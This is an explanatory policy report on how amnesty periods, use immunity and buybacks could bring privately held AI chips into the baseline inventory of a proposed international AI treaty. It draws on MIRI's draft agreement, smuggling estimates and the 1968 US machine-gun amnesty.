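# Amnesty periods and safe harbors for late declaration of privately held AI chips

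## Why a chip agreement needs a first count, and how an amnesty changes an owner's choice

An AI chip amnesty is a fixed period in which people and companies may declare the specialized AI processors they hold without being punished for having held them. The idea comes from proposals for international agreements to limit AI development, which would need an inventory of the world's AI chips before anyone could enforce limits on their use. Many of those chips are privately owned, and whatever deadline governments set, some owners will miss it and others will deliberately stay silent. Governments have faced the same problem with machine guns, untaxed income and violations by companies, and have tried grace periods, reduced penalties and cash payments. The completeness of the count depends largely on how long the amnesty lasts, what immunity it gives declarants and how much the government pays.

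### What the agreements would count

An AI chip is a processor specialized for training or running AI models, such as Nvidia's H100 or Google's TPU. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) takes its legal boundary from US export controls, which identify advanced chips by total performance, performance density, or whether the maker markets them for data centers.

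An agreement could in principle track another ingredient of AI, such as electricity or algorithms. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) found both harder to account for without intrusion, because electricity has too many other uses and stored algorithms take up almost no space. Chips are physical objects with few uses outside AI, and fewer than 20 facilities fabricate the most advanced ones. Scher and Thiergart also prefer counting chips to hunting for data centers. Only a small fraction of the world's tens of thousands of data centers are likely to house AI chips, and developers are learning to spread one training run across several sites.

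Their method is to locate the chips at a starting point and then monitor them, with inspectors checking random samples and cameras covering the racks. New chips can be tracked from the factory, but the millions already sold have no such starting point because, as far as Scher and Thiergart know, nobody has tracked them centrally. Somebody therefore has to ask the owners, whose answers make up the baseline declaration, the first inventory against which inspectors make all later checks. One draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would require this declaration to list each chip's location, type and, where available, serial number.

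An inspector at a declared site compares the racks with the register. A chip that never entered the register leaves no empty slot, so the inspector finds nothing missing. Baker (2023) explains in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that nuclear inspections have the same weakness. States report where their uranium and plutonium are, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check the reports. If seals and cameras show that nobody has touched a container, the agency concludes that its earlier figure is still correct. This procedure can keep a correct first count accurate for years, but it cannot fix a first count that left something out. The agency's older system concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones, although every weapons program behind them became known or ended before it produced a weapon.

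Baker points out that even a false declaration helps inspectors, because a detailed lie is easier to disprove. Syria told the agency that it had bought large quantities of the mineral barite to shield hospital radiation rooms, but the shipping documents indicated that it was for acid filtration. An owner who declares nothing gives inspectors no story to test. Baker and colleagues therefore ask that declarations be complete as well as correct, and note that a rational violator will cheat wherever detection is least likely. If inspections at declared sites are strict but the baseline misses many chips, detection is least likely outside the register.

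### Amnesty, safe harbor, use immunity and buyback

Several legal devices can encourage owners to declare what they have kept undeclared, and writers often confuse them. An amnesty lasts for a fixed period. For example, a city might let residents hand in unregistered pistols during March without being prosecuted. A safe harbor stays open indefinitely to anyone who meets its conditions, as when a tax authority halves the penalty for people who correct a return before an audit begins.

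Use immunity bars prosecutors from using a declaration as evidence against the person or firm that made it. Suppose a firm registers twelve chips on a form that shows it bought them from a smuggler. Prosecutors could not use the form against the firm, but they could still bring a case based on customs records that they found independently. A buyback also pays owners to surrender the item, such as $500 for each rifle of a newly banned type. A single program can combine these devices, and a buyback without some form of amnesty would expose owners to prosecution when they came to collect payment.

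### The owner's choice

The standard account of why people report their own violations is Kaplow and Shavell's *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994). In their model, an authority examines people with probability p, and a person found to have committed a violation pays a sanction s. A person who reports before being examined pays a smaller sanction r for certain and avoids examination. Someone who cares only about the average outcome reports if r is no more than p times s. With a $100,000 fine and a one-in-ten chance of detection, that person reports if the reduced fine is $10,000 or less. If the authority sets r equal to p times s, would-be violators expect to lose as much as before, so deterrence does not change, and the authority saves the cost of examining those who report.

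For a chip owner the choice takes this form. The owner declares when

P − D ≥ (1 − p)V − pF

P is what the owner receives or keeps after declaring, and D is the cost of declaring, including any liability that immunity does not cover. V is the value of a hidden chip, p is the chance that the authorities find it, and F is the penalty on top of losing it. The right-hand side is the value of hiding, since the owner keeps V if the authorities don't find the chip and pays F if they do. The condition can be rearranged as (V − P) + D ≤ p(V + F), which is again Kaplow and Shavell's rule that what the owner gives up by declaring must not exceed the expected loss from hiding.

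C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, found Chinese universities and research institutions buying at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million, about $30,000 each. If a chip is worth $30,000, the penalty F is $50,000 and the chance of detection is one in ten, hiding the chip is worth 0.9 × $30,000 − 0.1 × $50,000, or $22,000. If declaring costs the owner $10,000 in fees and legal exposure, the price must reach $32,000, more than the chip is worth. With full immunity and no other cost, $22,000 is enough. If the chance of detection rises to one in two, hiding is worth minus $10,000, and an owner with full immunity declares without any payment.

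| Chance of detection (p) | Value of hiding | Lowest sufficient price if D = $10,000 | Lowest sufficient price if D = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $22,000 | $32,000 | $22,000 |
| 0.25 | $10,000 | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| 0.375 | $0 | $10,000 | $0 |
| 0.5 | −$10,000 | $0 | $0 |

An amnesty mainly lowers D, which affects the decision much more than F does when detection is unlikely. The owner bears D for certain but pays F only if inspectors find the chip. At p = 0.1, removing $10,000 of liability changes the decision as much as adding $100,000 to the penalty. To make hiding worthless at that probability by penalty alone, the government would have to set F at $270,000, nine times the value of the chip. Kaplow and Shavell cap sanctions at what the offender can pay.

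P also need not be cash. An owner who may keep using the chip at a monitored site retains much of its value, so registration costs the government less than a buyback. But in the one-in-ten case with D at $10,000, even an owner who keeps the full $30,000 by registering would be $2,000 better off staying silent.

That liability can fall on people who did nothing knowingly wrong. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Tavenner, in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that a chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller on its way to the user. Any of those sales can be the illegal one. The last buyer may not know which, and could fear that filling in a form that asks for the chip's history would lead to a court case.

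The other numbers are less certain. V rises when chips are scarce. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of smuggling into China by a research institute that tracks AI hardware, includes a broker's order of 2,400 chips for $120 million, or $50,000 each. At that value, with one-in-ten detection, hiding a chip is worth $40,000. An agreement that restricted new chips could also raise prices. For p, Epoch AI assumes that between 10 and 80 percent of diverted computing power is detected, with a median of 25 percent. That is a guess about smuggling schemes, many of them large, and a single server in a back room might well be harder to find.

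In this framework, once r falls below p times s, people considering a violation expect a lighter penalty, so more of them go ahead. This matters little for chips bought lawfully before an agreement existed, since nobody wished to deter those purchases and they have already happened. It matters for smuggled chips, because their buyers may take one amnesty as a sign that another will follow. However, Kaplow and Shavell argue that the discount for confessing should be largest when the authorities have the least evidence, as in the opening months of a chip register, before inspectors have learned where to look.

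The inequality leaves out a good deal, including owners who do not know the rule. Kaplow and Shavell concede that some violators do not, and give the example of a firm unaware that one of its chemicals is a regulated toxic substance. A laboratory with an old server of AI chips could be in the same position, and even a generous amnesty would not lead it to declare the chips if it had not heard of the offer.

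Distrust can enter the formula only through the owner's estimate of D. An owner who thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the government will break its promise and impose the $50,000 penalty faces an expected cost of $10,000, whatever the statute says, and the necessary price rises back to $32,000. Other owners may refuse because they regard the agreement as illegitimate, and no value of P would persuade them. Risk aversion helps the government, since a cautious owner will accept a worse price to be rid of the uncertainty.

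The formula's most awkward omission is time, because it treats p, the chance of detection, as fixed when an owner with enough time can lower it. If an owner can cut that chance from one in two at home to one in ten by hiding the chip in a warehouse or shipping it abroad, the value of hiding rises from minus $10,000 to $22,000. The $32,000 gain is more than the chip's price and would cover considerable concealment expenses. A longer amnesty window gives slow and poorly informed owners more time to declare, but it also gives others more time to move their chips.

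### The unknown total

Owners differ in their costs, their trust and their chances of detection, so any amnesty offer will persuade some to declare but not others. Completeness is the share of covered items that are declared. The register gives the number declared, but nobody knows the total.

Smuggled chips are the hardest to count. Epoch AI added up public allegations of diverted or missing chips and reached almost 300,000 H100-equivalents (each the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100) by the end of 2025. In the interview with Tavenner, Feldgoise compared the trade to an iceberg and said it makes a great difference whether 50 or 90 percent is under water. With 300,000 units known, the total would be 600,000 in the first case and 3 million in the second. After discounting for allegations that may prove false and adding evidence from the resale market in China, Epoch AI estimated a median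 of 660,000, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. If an amnesty brought in 200,000 of those units, the organizers could not tell whether they had found 12.5 percent of the total or 69 percent.

The lawful stock is better known, but nobody has counted it either. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* infers holdings from vendors' revenue, analysts' estimates and press reports, and it assigns a significant minority of the total to "Other". Vendors book a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a company that assembles servers and passes them on. In April 2026 Epoch AI (2026) found that it had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "Other" category, and it cut its world total by about 1 million H100-equivalents, or some 5 percent. The correction was larger than Epoch AI's median estimate of all the AI chips smuggled into China. Epoch AI also estimates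 that the world's AI computing capacity tripled during 2025.

Inspectors can estimate the total number of chips from supply records. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes checking a chip registry against factory output logs, customs papers and purchase data, and similar comparisons have already exposed gaps. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, according to press reports that Epoch AI used, but Nvidia's survey of the company's sites found equipment equivalent to about 86,000. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of corresponding exports. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* treats this mismatch as consistent with smuggling. Inspectors can use such gaps to estimate roughly how much hardware is missing, but not to identify who has it now.

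Even with a known total, the share declared would depend on whether one counted computing capacity or owners. Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. If only those five declared, the register would cover most of the capacity but a tiny fraction of the owners.

Chip counts also differ from capacity, because newer chips are faster. H100-equivalents are based on peak 8-bit operations per second, so one of Google's seventh-generation TPUs counts as about 2.3, while an older Nvidia A100 counts as roughly a third of one. If the only holders are nine universities with 100 A100s each and one company with 9,000 of the TPUs, and only the universities declare, the register contains 90 percent of the holders, 9 percent of the chips and a little over 1 percent of the capacity.

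Capacity is the closest of these measures to what an agreement would limit, but a register that covers a high percentage of it can still miss many chips. The world total was around 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so a register that was 99 percent complete would miss 200,000. Baker and colleagues set their threshold for large-scale AI work at thousands of high-end chips. The missing chips would be hard to use together if tens of thousands of owners held a few each, but they could also make up forty clusters of 5,000, and Scher and Thiergart expect that clusters of about that size could jointly carry out a large training run.

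## A draft agreement that gives governments 120 days to register AI chips

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that wants governments to halt the race toward superhuman AI, published a draft treaty that sets dates for the first count of chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would have the United States and China lead a coalition that bans AI training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP, the arithmetic steps in training) and monitors those above 10²². Article V requires the chip inventory that these limits depend on, and Appendix D explains how governments would find the chips. The MIRI team describes its numbers as best guesses that need further study.

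### What Article V requires

The inventory applies to any "covered chip cluster", a set of AI chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of capacity. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, share a fast network connection or work together on the same job. Three servers in one building with eight H100s each would qualify. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* compares a cluster of that size to one at a well-funded university lab.

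The MIRI team chose this threshold partly because such a cluster trains slowly. The team estimates that 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. It also thinks clusters of fewer than 100 H100s may be quite difficult to find, so a lower threshold would be harder to enforce.

Each government would have 120 days after the agreement took effect to locate its covered clusters, inventory them and move them into monitored facilities. By the same deadline, it would send a register of these clusters to the Coalition Technical Body, the agreement's international inspectorate, and then update the register at least every 90 days. Article V forbids governments to split up clusters to evade the rule. Without that ban, 48 H100s could be split among three buildings, 16 in each, and not have to be registered. But its wording does not clearly cover a private owner who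 split up a cluster before the agreement took effect.

Governments also have 120 days to enter covered clusters in their registers. Under Appendix D, every person or organization with a covered cluster must report it to their own government on day 1. An owner who reports on day 90 is late, but the government can still register the cluster on time.

### The timetable and its late declarations

Appendix D sets target dates for finding clusters of each size. The last column of the table below gives the MIRI team's estimate of how long the smallest cluster in each group would take to complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the largest the agreement would allow.

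| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Target date | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10,000 | Day 1 | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | Day 10 | 12 days |
| 100 to 1,000 | Day 100 | 117 days |
| 16 to 100 | Year 2 | 2 years |

The dates follow the training times closely, so the smallest cluster in each group would be found at about the time it could reach the limit. Larger clusters in the same group train faster. One with 99 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 118 days, and six times within the two years.

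The timetable conflicts with Article V for clusters of 16 to 100. Suppose a laboratory owns 50 H100s. It must report them on day 1, and its government must register and move them by day 120. Yet the appendix gives investigators until year 2 to find clusters of this size, which makes sense only if some owners fail to report. If investigators find the laboratory's cluster on day 400, the government is 280 days late and the laboratory is 399 days late. The government can add the cluster to its register at the next 90-day update, but the draft has no procedure for dealing with the late owner.

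Starting with the largest clusters helps because they can train fastest, are the easiest to find, and hold most of the chips. Governments may also need time to build space for the chips they relocate. In its notes on Article V, the MIRI team discusses a version that would stage the legal deadlines too. Data centers with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents would have 10 days, those with more than 10,000 would have another 30 days, and smaller ones would follow. Inspectors could then expand their work as their capacity grew.

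The team's main worry about staging is that states could use the extra time to hide chips and set up secret data centers. Private owners could do the same. Someone with 60 H100s who read Appendix D would learn that investigators planned to concentrate on larger clusters until day 100, and could use those months to move the chips somewhere harder to find. Under the appendix, personnel would go to major data centers on day 1 to stop anyone from smuggling chips out, but no government could do that at every laboratory and small company. Requiring all owners to report on day 1 removes the excuse that their deadline had not arrived, but it does not make small clusters easier to find.

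### How chips are spread across clusters

The MIRI team expects governments to register most chips quickly but to take much longer to register most clusters. It assumes that cluster sizes follow a Pareto distribution, with many small clusters and a few very large ones that hold much of the chip total. The share of clusters larger than x is (16/x)ᵃ, where a higher a means fewer large clusters.

A made-up example shows how much the number of small clusters depends on the exponent, a. Suppose clusters range from 16 to 1 million H100-equivalents. If a is 0.7, about 72 percent of the clusters are smaller than 100 H100-equivalents, and they hold about 3 percent of the capacity. If a is 0.9, about 81 percent are that small, and they hold about 10 percent. With a world total of 20 million H100-equivalents, there would be about 15,000 of these small clusters in the first case and 55,000 in the second.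 Larger clusters would hold most of the capacity either way, but the number of small owners who had to register would almost quadruple.

The data behind the MIRI team's curve cannot settle this question. They come from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), which compiled public information on about 500 systems. The dataset covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity in such systems and leaves out any system with less than 1 percent of the leading system's performance at the time. In March 2025 the leader was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 chips, so a new system needed the equivalent of about 2,000 of its chips to be included. Some older systems in the dataset are smaller, but the curve rests on little recent evidence for clusters of 16 to 100 chips.

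The figures are also becoming outdated. Epoch AI found that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Broadcom alone shipped Google TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. Pilz and colleagues had recorded 850,000 H100-equivalents for the entire United States in March 2025, in a dataset they knew was incomplete.

Faster chips also bring smaller machines under the rule. In Epoch AI's smuggling figures, one Nvidia B200 counts as roughly 2.5 H100s, so a single server with eight B200s would have about 20 H100-equivalents and exceed the threshold. Its owner might not think of one server as a cluster. The MIRI team suggests that the threshold might need to fall to 8 H100-equivalents.

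An amnesty would matter little to the companies that own the largest data centers. Pilz and colleagues found that companies owned about 80 percent of the computing power in their dataset, and the biggest sites are visible from satellites. Owners of small clusters are more likely to declare late, because they do not know the rule, fear prosecution, or do not want to give up hardware they depend on, such as a start-up's own server.

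### Smuggled chips

The MIRI team thinks smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Epoch AI's later estimate of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents overlaps with most of that range. Both ranges are wide because most of the evidence comes from court cases, journalists and sellers' own claims.

The same evidence gives some idea of how many chips each buyer has. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for export-controlled chips. Among the listings that gave the seller's stock, those for servers averaged about 1,200 chips and those for separate cards about 400, but CNAS (2025) warned that the data were patchy and probably unreliable. Reporters whose work Epoch AI reviewed heard of companies ordering 200 or 300 chips at a time, and of a single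 order for 2,000. Some sellers handled only dozens a month.

These quantities suggest that many smuggled chips are in clusters of several hundred, which governments should find by day 100, and that others are in smaller clusters, for which the deadline is year 2. If all 660,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's median estimate were in clusters of 250, there would be 2,640 clusters to find. If the average were 40, there would be 16,500. Some clusters may be much larger, because two alleged schemes account for about 90 percent of the capacity in Epoch AI's list of diversion cases.

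### How governments would find small clusters

Satellites and electricity records help reveal large data centers but are of little use for finding small clusters. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so 16 of them use roughly 11 kilowatts, which could easily go unnoticed in an office building. For clusters of this size, the draft agreement rates only four domestic methods as very useful. Two of them, mandatory reporting and programs that pay for or store chips, depend on owners coming forward, and the other two are sting operations and monitoring of the black market.

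As a partial check, governments would collect several years of sales records from chip designers such as Nvidia and Huawei and server makers such as Dell and Supermicro, then compare the buyers with the owners who had reported. This should work well for a university that bought directly from a large supplier, but it works less well for chips that have been resold several times. The MIRI team rates sales records as only somewhat useful for clusters of 100 or fewer chips.

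It gives whistleblowers the same rating inside a country, but considers them very useful for checking on other governments. Article X would use confidential channels and offers of asylum to protect employees, suppliers and others who report concealed chips in good faith. The team also considers paying them, but notes that governments might see this as rewarding people for betraying their own country. Whistleblowers are probably more likely to expose a company with fifty staff than an owner whose server only one other person knows about.

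### What a late owner would receive

Under the draft, governments could compensate owners by buying their chips outright, or by letting them keep the chips in a monitored facility and use them remotely. Governments could also offer subsidized electricity as an inducement. The MIRI team does not consider remote use a great burden, since cloud customers already work this way. It would still burden an owner who bought a server to keep sensitive data in the building. The team expects that these programs could account for a large part of the domestic effort, but it sets no prices.

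Governments could also buy broken chips at a reduced price and certify their destruction. Until a broken chip is certified as destroyed, Article V counts it as a working one, so that nobody can repair it later and use it in secret. A laboratory with 14 working H100s and four broken ones would therefore count as having 18, and would have to register them.

The draft's articles and appendices contain no amnesty, safe harbor or use immunity for owners who declare late, and they set no penalty for them either. Article IX requires governments to punish people who carry out banned research, but Article V has no equivalent for undeclared chips, and the sanctions in Article XI are aimed at states. Each country would have to decide how to treat an owner who came forward on day 200.

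The whistleblower protections do not fill this gap. They forbid retaliation, including criminal prosecution, against anyone with relevant information who reports a violation. An owner who reported his own cluster might try to claim them, but punishing him for having kept the chips is different from punishing him for reporting them. The draft does not mention owners who report themselves, so he could not be sure he was safe from punishment.

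An owner who missed the deadline would have few ways to get rid of the chips other than declaring them. Police might be posing as buyers, and Article V prohibits destroying chips without official oversight. If declaring could lead to prosecution, keeping the chips hidden might well seem safest.

A late declaration could also reveal other violations. The draft requires governments to report any training run above 10²² FLOP before it begins, and 100 H100s can pass that level in little more than a day. It also bans further training of existing models beyond 10²³ FLOP, which 16 H100s would reach in about 73 days. A laboratory that had spent three months adapting a freely available model on an unregistered server might have broken this rule, and immunity for possessing the chips would not cover that violation.

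Smuggled chips raise a further difficulty, because the Coalition Technical Body must give everything it receives, including the registers, to both the American and Chinese governments. Selling export-controlled chips is not illegal inside China, according to Epoch AI, so a Chinese owner might have little to fear at home. But the register would include serial numbers where available, and American investigators could use them to trace the chips to whoever had broken US export law. A Chinese promise of immunity would not bind American prosecutors. To reassure these owners and their suppliers, both governments would have to agree on how they could use the declarations.

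### Other registries and the bills in Congress

MIRI's researchers had published an earlier version of the treaty, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, to accompany the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. This draft has the same threshold of 16 H100-equivalents and the same 120-day deadline, but it would create an international agency with a 15-member council. The agency would keep the details of declared training runs from other governments unless it found a violation. A similar rule for chip registers might make owners less afraid to declare their chips.

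A registry could also begin with the companies that make and sell chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes giving each advanced chip a unique identifier and recording every transfer until the chip is destroyed. Reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would be enough to start. The last recorded holder of a missing chip would be responsible for it, and random audits would check the records. This is much simpler than collecting declarations from thousands of owners, but it would not locate chips already resold without a record. An amnesty under this system would matter most to distributors and resellers, who might otherwise conceal a past sale to avoid blame.

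The US Congress has been considering a narrower measure, the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025. It would require a way to verify the location of advanced chips sent abroad, such as an inspection, a statement from the company or a signal from the chip itself. The Semiconductor Industry Association opposed the bill in March 2026 and said its tracking requirements might be infeasible. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, later said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

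The bill had not become law by mid-November 2026. It was then one of three chip-security bills being considered for the Senate's version of the annual defense bill. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defense bill by mid-October. Negotiators were expected to release the final text in December.

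*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a writer without legal training, examines the version of the bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March. The bill would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the location requirement. Rehman objects that the audits it lists are "periodic" and need not be random, so a company could move chips before the auditors arrived. The requirement would apply to chips exported or transferred abroad. It would not produce a list of the chips already in private hands in the United States or require their owners to declare them.

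## The 1968 amnesty for unregistered machine guns in the United States

In November 1968 the federal government gave Americans 30 days to register machine guns and certain other weapons that they held illegally, and it has not repeated the offer. The draft chip agreement lets each country decide how to treat owners who declare their chips late. In doing so, the United States would have to follow the constitutional rule that led Congress to promise immunity in 1968.

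### When registering was a confession

The National Firearms Act of 1934 covered weapons that Congress associated with gangsters, including machine guns, silencers and short-barreled shotguns. Anyone who made or transferred one owed a $200 tax, which Congress set high enough to discourage the trade. People who already had such weapons could register them without paying the tax between July 26 and September 24, 1934.

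Some owners missed the deadline. *Will Not Comply*, an article in the gun magazine *Recoil*, traces the first silencer on the register to a Tulsa police officer who filed 81 days late. The local tax collector approved the form anyway. Eric Larson, a critic of the registry who has testified to Congress about its errors, wrote in *Small Arms Review* in 2000 that officials accepted late forms for many years, treating them like overdue tax returns but charging no penalty. Some of the forms are stamped "nonwillful violation". In practice this was a safe harbor, though it depended on an official judging that the owner had not meant to break the law.

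Filing late was risky, but failing to register was also a crime. Owners who had acquired a weapon through a properly taxed and recorded transfer did not have to register it again, so the duty fell mainly on people who had obtained their weapons in some other way, which was usually illegal. The form asked where they kept the weapon and whether they had ever been convicted of a felony. The Treasury could then pass the answers to state authorities for use in prosecutions, according to *National Firearms Act*, a history by the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF).

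In *Haynes v. United States* (1968), the U.S. Supreme Court gave owners of unregistered firearms a defense against prosecution. Haynes had pleaded guilty in Texas to possessing an unregistered firearm, but argued that the charge violated his Fifth Amendment right not to be compelled to incriminate himself. The Court agreed, with only Chief Justice Warren dissenting. It distinguished the firearms form from paperwork required of the general public, because the form's questions were aimed at "a highly selective group inherently suspect of criminal activities". Anyone who answered them could expect a substantially higher chance of prosecution.

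The Court held that the privilege against self-incrimination was a full defense to charges of failing to register a weapon or possessing an unregistered one. It left the registration rules in place because a few of the people they covered, such as someone who had found a lost gun, might have committed no offense. The government had asked the Court to save the prosecutions by restricting how officials could use the forms, but the Court left any such restriction to Congress. According to ATF, the decision left the 1934 Act "virtually unenforceable".

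### What Congress offered

Larson found that the Treasury had already raised the idea of an amnesty in 1965, when it wanted to register bazookas, grenades and war trophies that it had earlier allowed owners to leave unregistered. After the *Haynes* ruling, Congress needed to offer owners immunity as well as time to register.

The Gun Control Act became law on October 22, 1968. Section 207(b), which the United States Code's *Machine Guns, Destructive Devices, and Certain Other Firearms* (2011) reproduces, required anyone with an unregistered weapon to register it between November 2 and December 1. In return, the government could not use the information "directly or indirectly" as evidence against the registrant for an earlier or simultaneous crime. Without the word "indirectly," police could have used a registrant's address to find the person who sold him the gun, and then called the seller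 to testify against him.

Congress put a similar rule into the permanent law as section 5848, with an exception for people who give false information. Both provisions grant use immunity rather than transactional immunity, which would bar any prosecution for the offense. The difference hardly mattered for possession, since registering the weapon made it legal to own under federal law, but it could matter for a soldier who had stolen the gun from an armory. *What You Didn't Know About the 1968 Machine Gun Amnesty*, from the firearms history website Forgotten Weapons, describes the amnesty as covering nearly any crime associated with the gun, including theft, which is broader than the text of section 207(b).

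Officials accepted registrations for almost any weapon from almost anyone. Felons could register and keep machine guns, and so could people in states that prohibited them. The form did not require fingerprints or a photograph.

After December 1, owners could no longer register weapons they already had. Only makers, manufacturers, importers and people transferring a registered weapon could add an entry to the registry. An unregistered weapon became contraband, and Larson gives the maximum penalty for a single violation as ten years in prison and a $10,000 fine. Closing registration to existing owners solved the constitutional problem, because nobody was required to confess to possession anymore. But it also ended the earlier practice of accepting late forms. A person who found a grandfather's unregistered machine gun in 1970 could surrender it without compensation or keep it illegally, but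 could not register it.

The Supreme Court upheld the new system in *United States v. Freed* (1971), a case about unregistered hand grenades. Justice Douglas wrote for the Court that the person transferring a weapon now registered it, not the person receiving it. The government could not use the paperwork to prosecute past or simultaneous offenses, and it told the Court that in practice it did not share the information with other authorities. The protection did not cover crimes the owner might commit later. The Court left open whether the Constitution required transactional immunity.

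The defendants had also argued that prosecutors should have to show criminal intent. Douglas held that prosecutors did not have to prove the defendants knew the grenades were unregistered. Ignorance of the register was therefore no defense, although it may have been one reason people missed the amnesty.

### How many weapons owners registered

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) reported that 57,258 weapons were registered during the amnesty (*Annual Report*, 1969). The IRS ran the registry at the time, so this is the closest thing to an original count. The total covers every type of weapon under the Act, and the IRS did not say how many were machine guns.

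Later figures differ from the IRS figure of 57,258. Larson put the original total at about 65,000 and reported that ATF counted 57,223 in 1996 and 57,238 in 1998. He attributed the decline partly to ATF's removal of collectors' items from the Act's coverage, and the slight rise to its restoration of missing entries when owners produced valid papers. Those changes could explain why ATF's counts differ from the IRS figure by 35 and 20, but not a drop from 65,000 to 57,258 within months of the amnesty, so the 65,000 figure is probably an estimate or a mistake.

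The amnesty did well compared with earlier registrations. Recoil's article reports that individuals had registered 51,297 weapons in the nearly 18 years to March 1952, and the amnesty brought in about 12 percent more in 30 days. The two totals do not cover quite the same weapons, because Congress had widened the Act to include grenades and other explosive devices.

These figures can't be used to calculate what share of unregistered machine guns the amnesty captured, because nobody knows how many weapons owners kept back. The best-known estimate is from Dan Shea, who wrote in *Small Arms Review* in 2009 that ATF had believed at the time that ten times as many machine guns went unregistered as registered. If so, the amnesty captured one machine gun in eleven, or 9 percent. Shea cited no document, and the passage in which the IRS reported the 57,258 registrations contains no such estimate. He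 was also arguing for a new amnesty, and a high estimate of unregistered guns supported his case.

The tenfold claim is hard to test even roughly. It would imply about 573,000 unregistered machine guns if all 57,258 weapons had been machine guns, or about 286,000 if half were. IRS agents seized 4,152 firearms in the year to June 1969, nearly four times as many as the year before. Even if every one of those had been an unregistered machine gun, the agents would have found only 0.7 percent of the larger stock or 1.5 percent of the smaller. Seizures that low could mean that the hidden stock was enormous, or that it was modest but well hidden. Planners should therefore treat the tenfold figure as an unverified recollection and not use it to predict how many chips an amnesty would miss.

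### Why owners stayed away

Under the 1968 amnesty, an owner who registered a machine gun kept it and could later sell it legally, so in the earlier inequality P was about equal to V, and immunity kept D low. Registering should have been the better choice even if the chance of detection was tiny. Some criminals would still have refused because they wanted untraceable guns. But the inequality doesn't explain why a veteran would leave a souvenir gun unregistered, so the reason must be something it omits.

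The deadline came only 40 days after the law was signed, and the first 11 passed before registration opened. In that time an owner had to hear of the law, work out that it covered his weapon and get the form to Washington. Owners of deactivated war trophies had particular reason to be confused, because the Treasury had once told them that the Act did not cover their guns.

Shea calls the amnesty "poorly advertised and little-known", but the IRS described a large campaign, with press conferences, newspaper columns and public notices showing the weapons that the law covered. The IRS reported sending information to 200,000 gun dealers and to police in about 10,000 agencies, and it counted 25 million hunters and 100,000 gun collectors among its audience. The campaign also had to explain new rules on imports and dealer licenses, which may have interested most of these people more than the amnesty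 did. It probably reached active gun owners better than people who had a machine gun but didn't otherwise follow gun news, such as a widow with a German submachine gun in the attic.

Military service overseas may have kept other owners from registering, since the amnesty fell during the Vietnam War and section 207(b) made no exception for people abroad. The evidence for this is weak, as it comes from a reader's question on the Forgotten Weapons site about whether deployed troops ever received another chance.

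According to Forgotten Weapons, some collectors suspected that the amnesty was a trap to identify and arrest them, and others expected registration to lead to confiscation. They had some reason for the first suspicion. Until January 1968, the government had prosecuted people for failing to file a form that could be used to convict them. Congress had since changed the law, but owners had to trust officials to follow it.

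A longer window would have helped owners who were abroad or had not heard of the law. It might also have reassured some suspicious owners, who had almost no time in thirty days to see whether the police arrested anyone who registered early. But owners who feared confiscation worried about what a future government would do with the list, and a few more months would not have resolved that worry.

### The power to declare another amnesty

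Section 207(d) allows the Treasury secretary to reopen registration through further amnesties of up to 90 days each, with immunity from liability, if they would serve the purposes of the Act. It sets no limit on the number of amnesties. The immunity is broader than the protection in section 207(b), which only restricted the use of evidence.

No secretary had used the power to declare another amnesty by the time ATF wrote *Registration of NFA Firearms*, a chapter of its handbook for owners and dealers. Registration windows for particular weapons, such as the 2023 window for pistols with stabilizing braces, have followed changes in how ATF classified those weapons. According to Larson, officials accepted some late registrations for years after December 1968. The Treasury's inspector general later concluded that this may have been illegal, because nobody had published the notice that section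 207(d) requires.

ATF's main objection to a new amnesty is that it could jeopardize pending investigations and prosecutions, because a defendant awaiting trial might register the weapon and claim immunity. In a list of disadvantages it gave two House committees in 1999, ATF also objected that felons and people whose states banned the weapons could register them. Larson replied that the government could exclude both groups. That would make an amnesty easier to defend politically, but their weapons, which may be the ones police most want to know about, would stay off the register.

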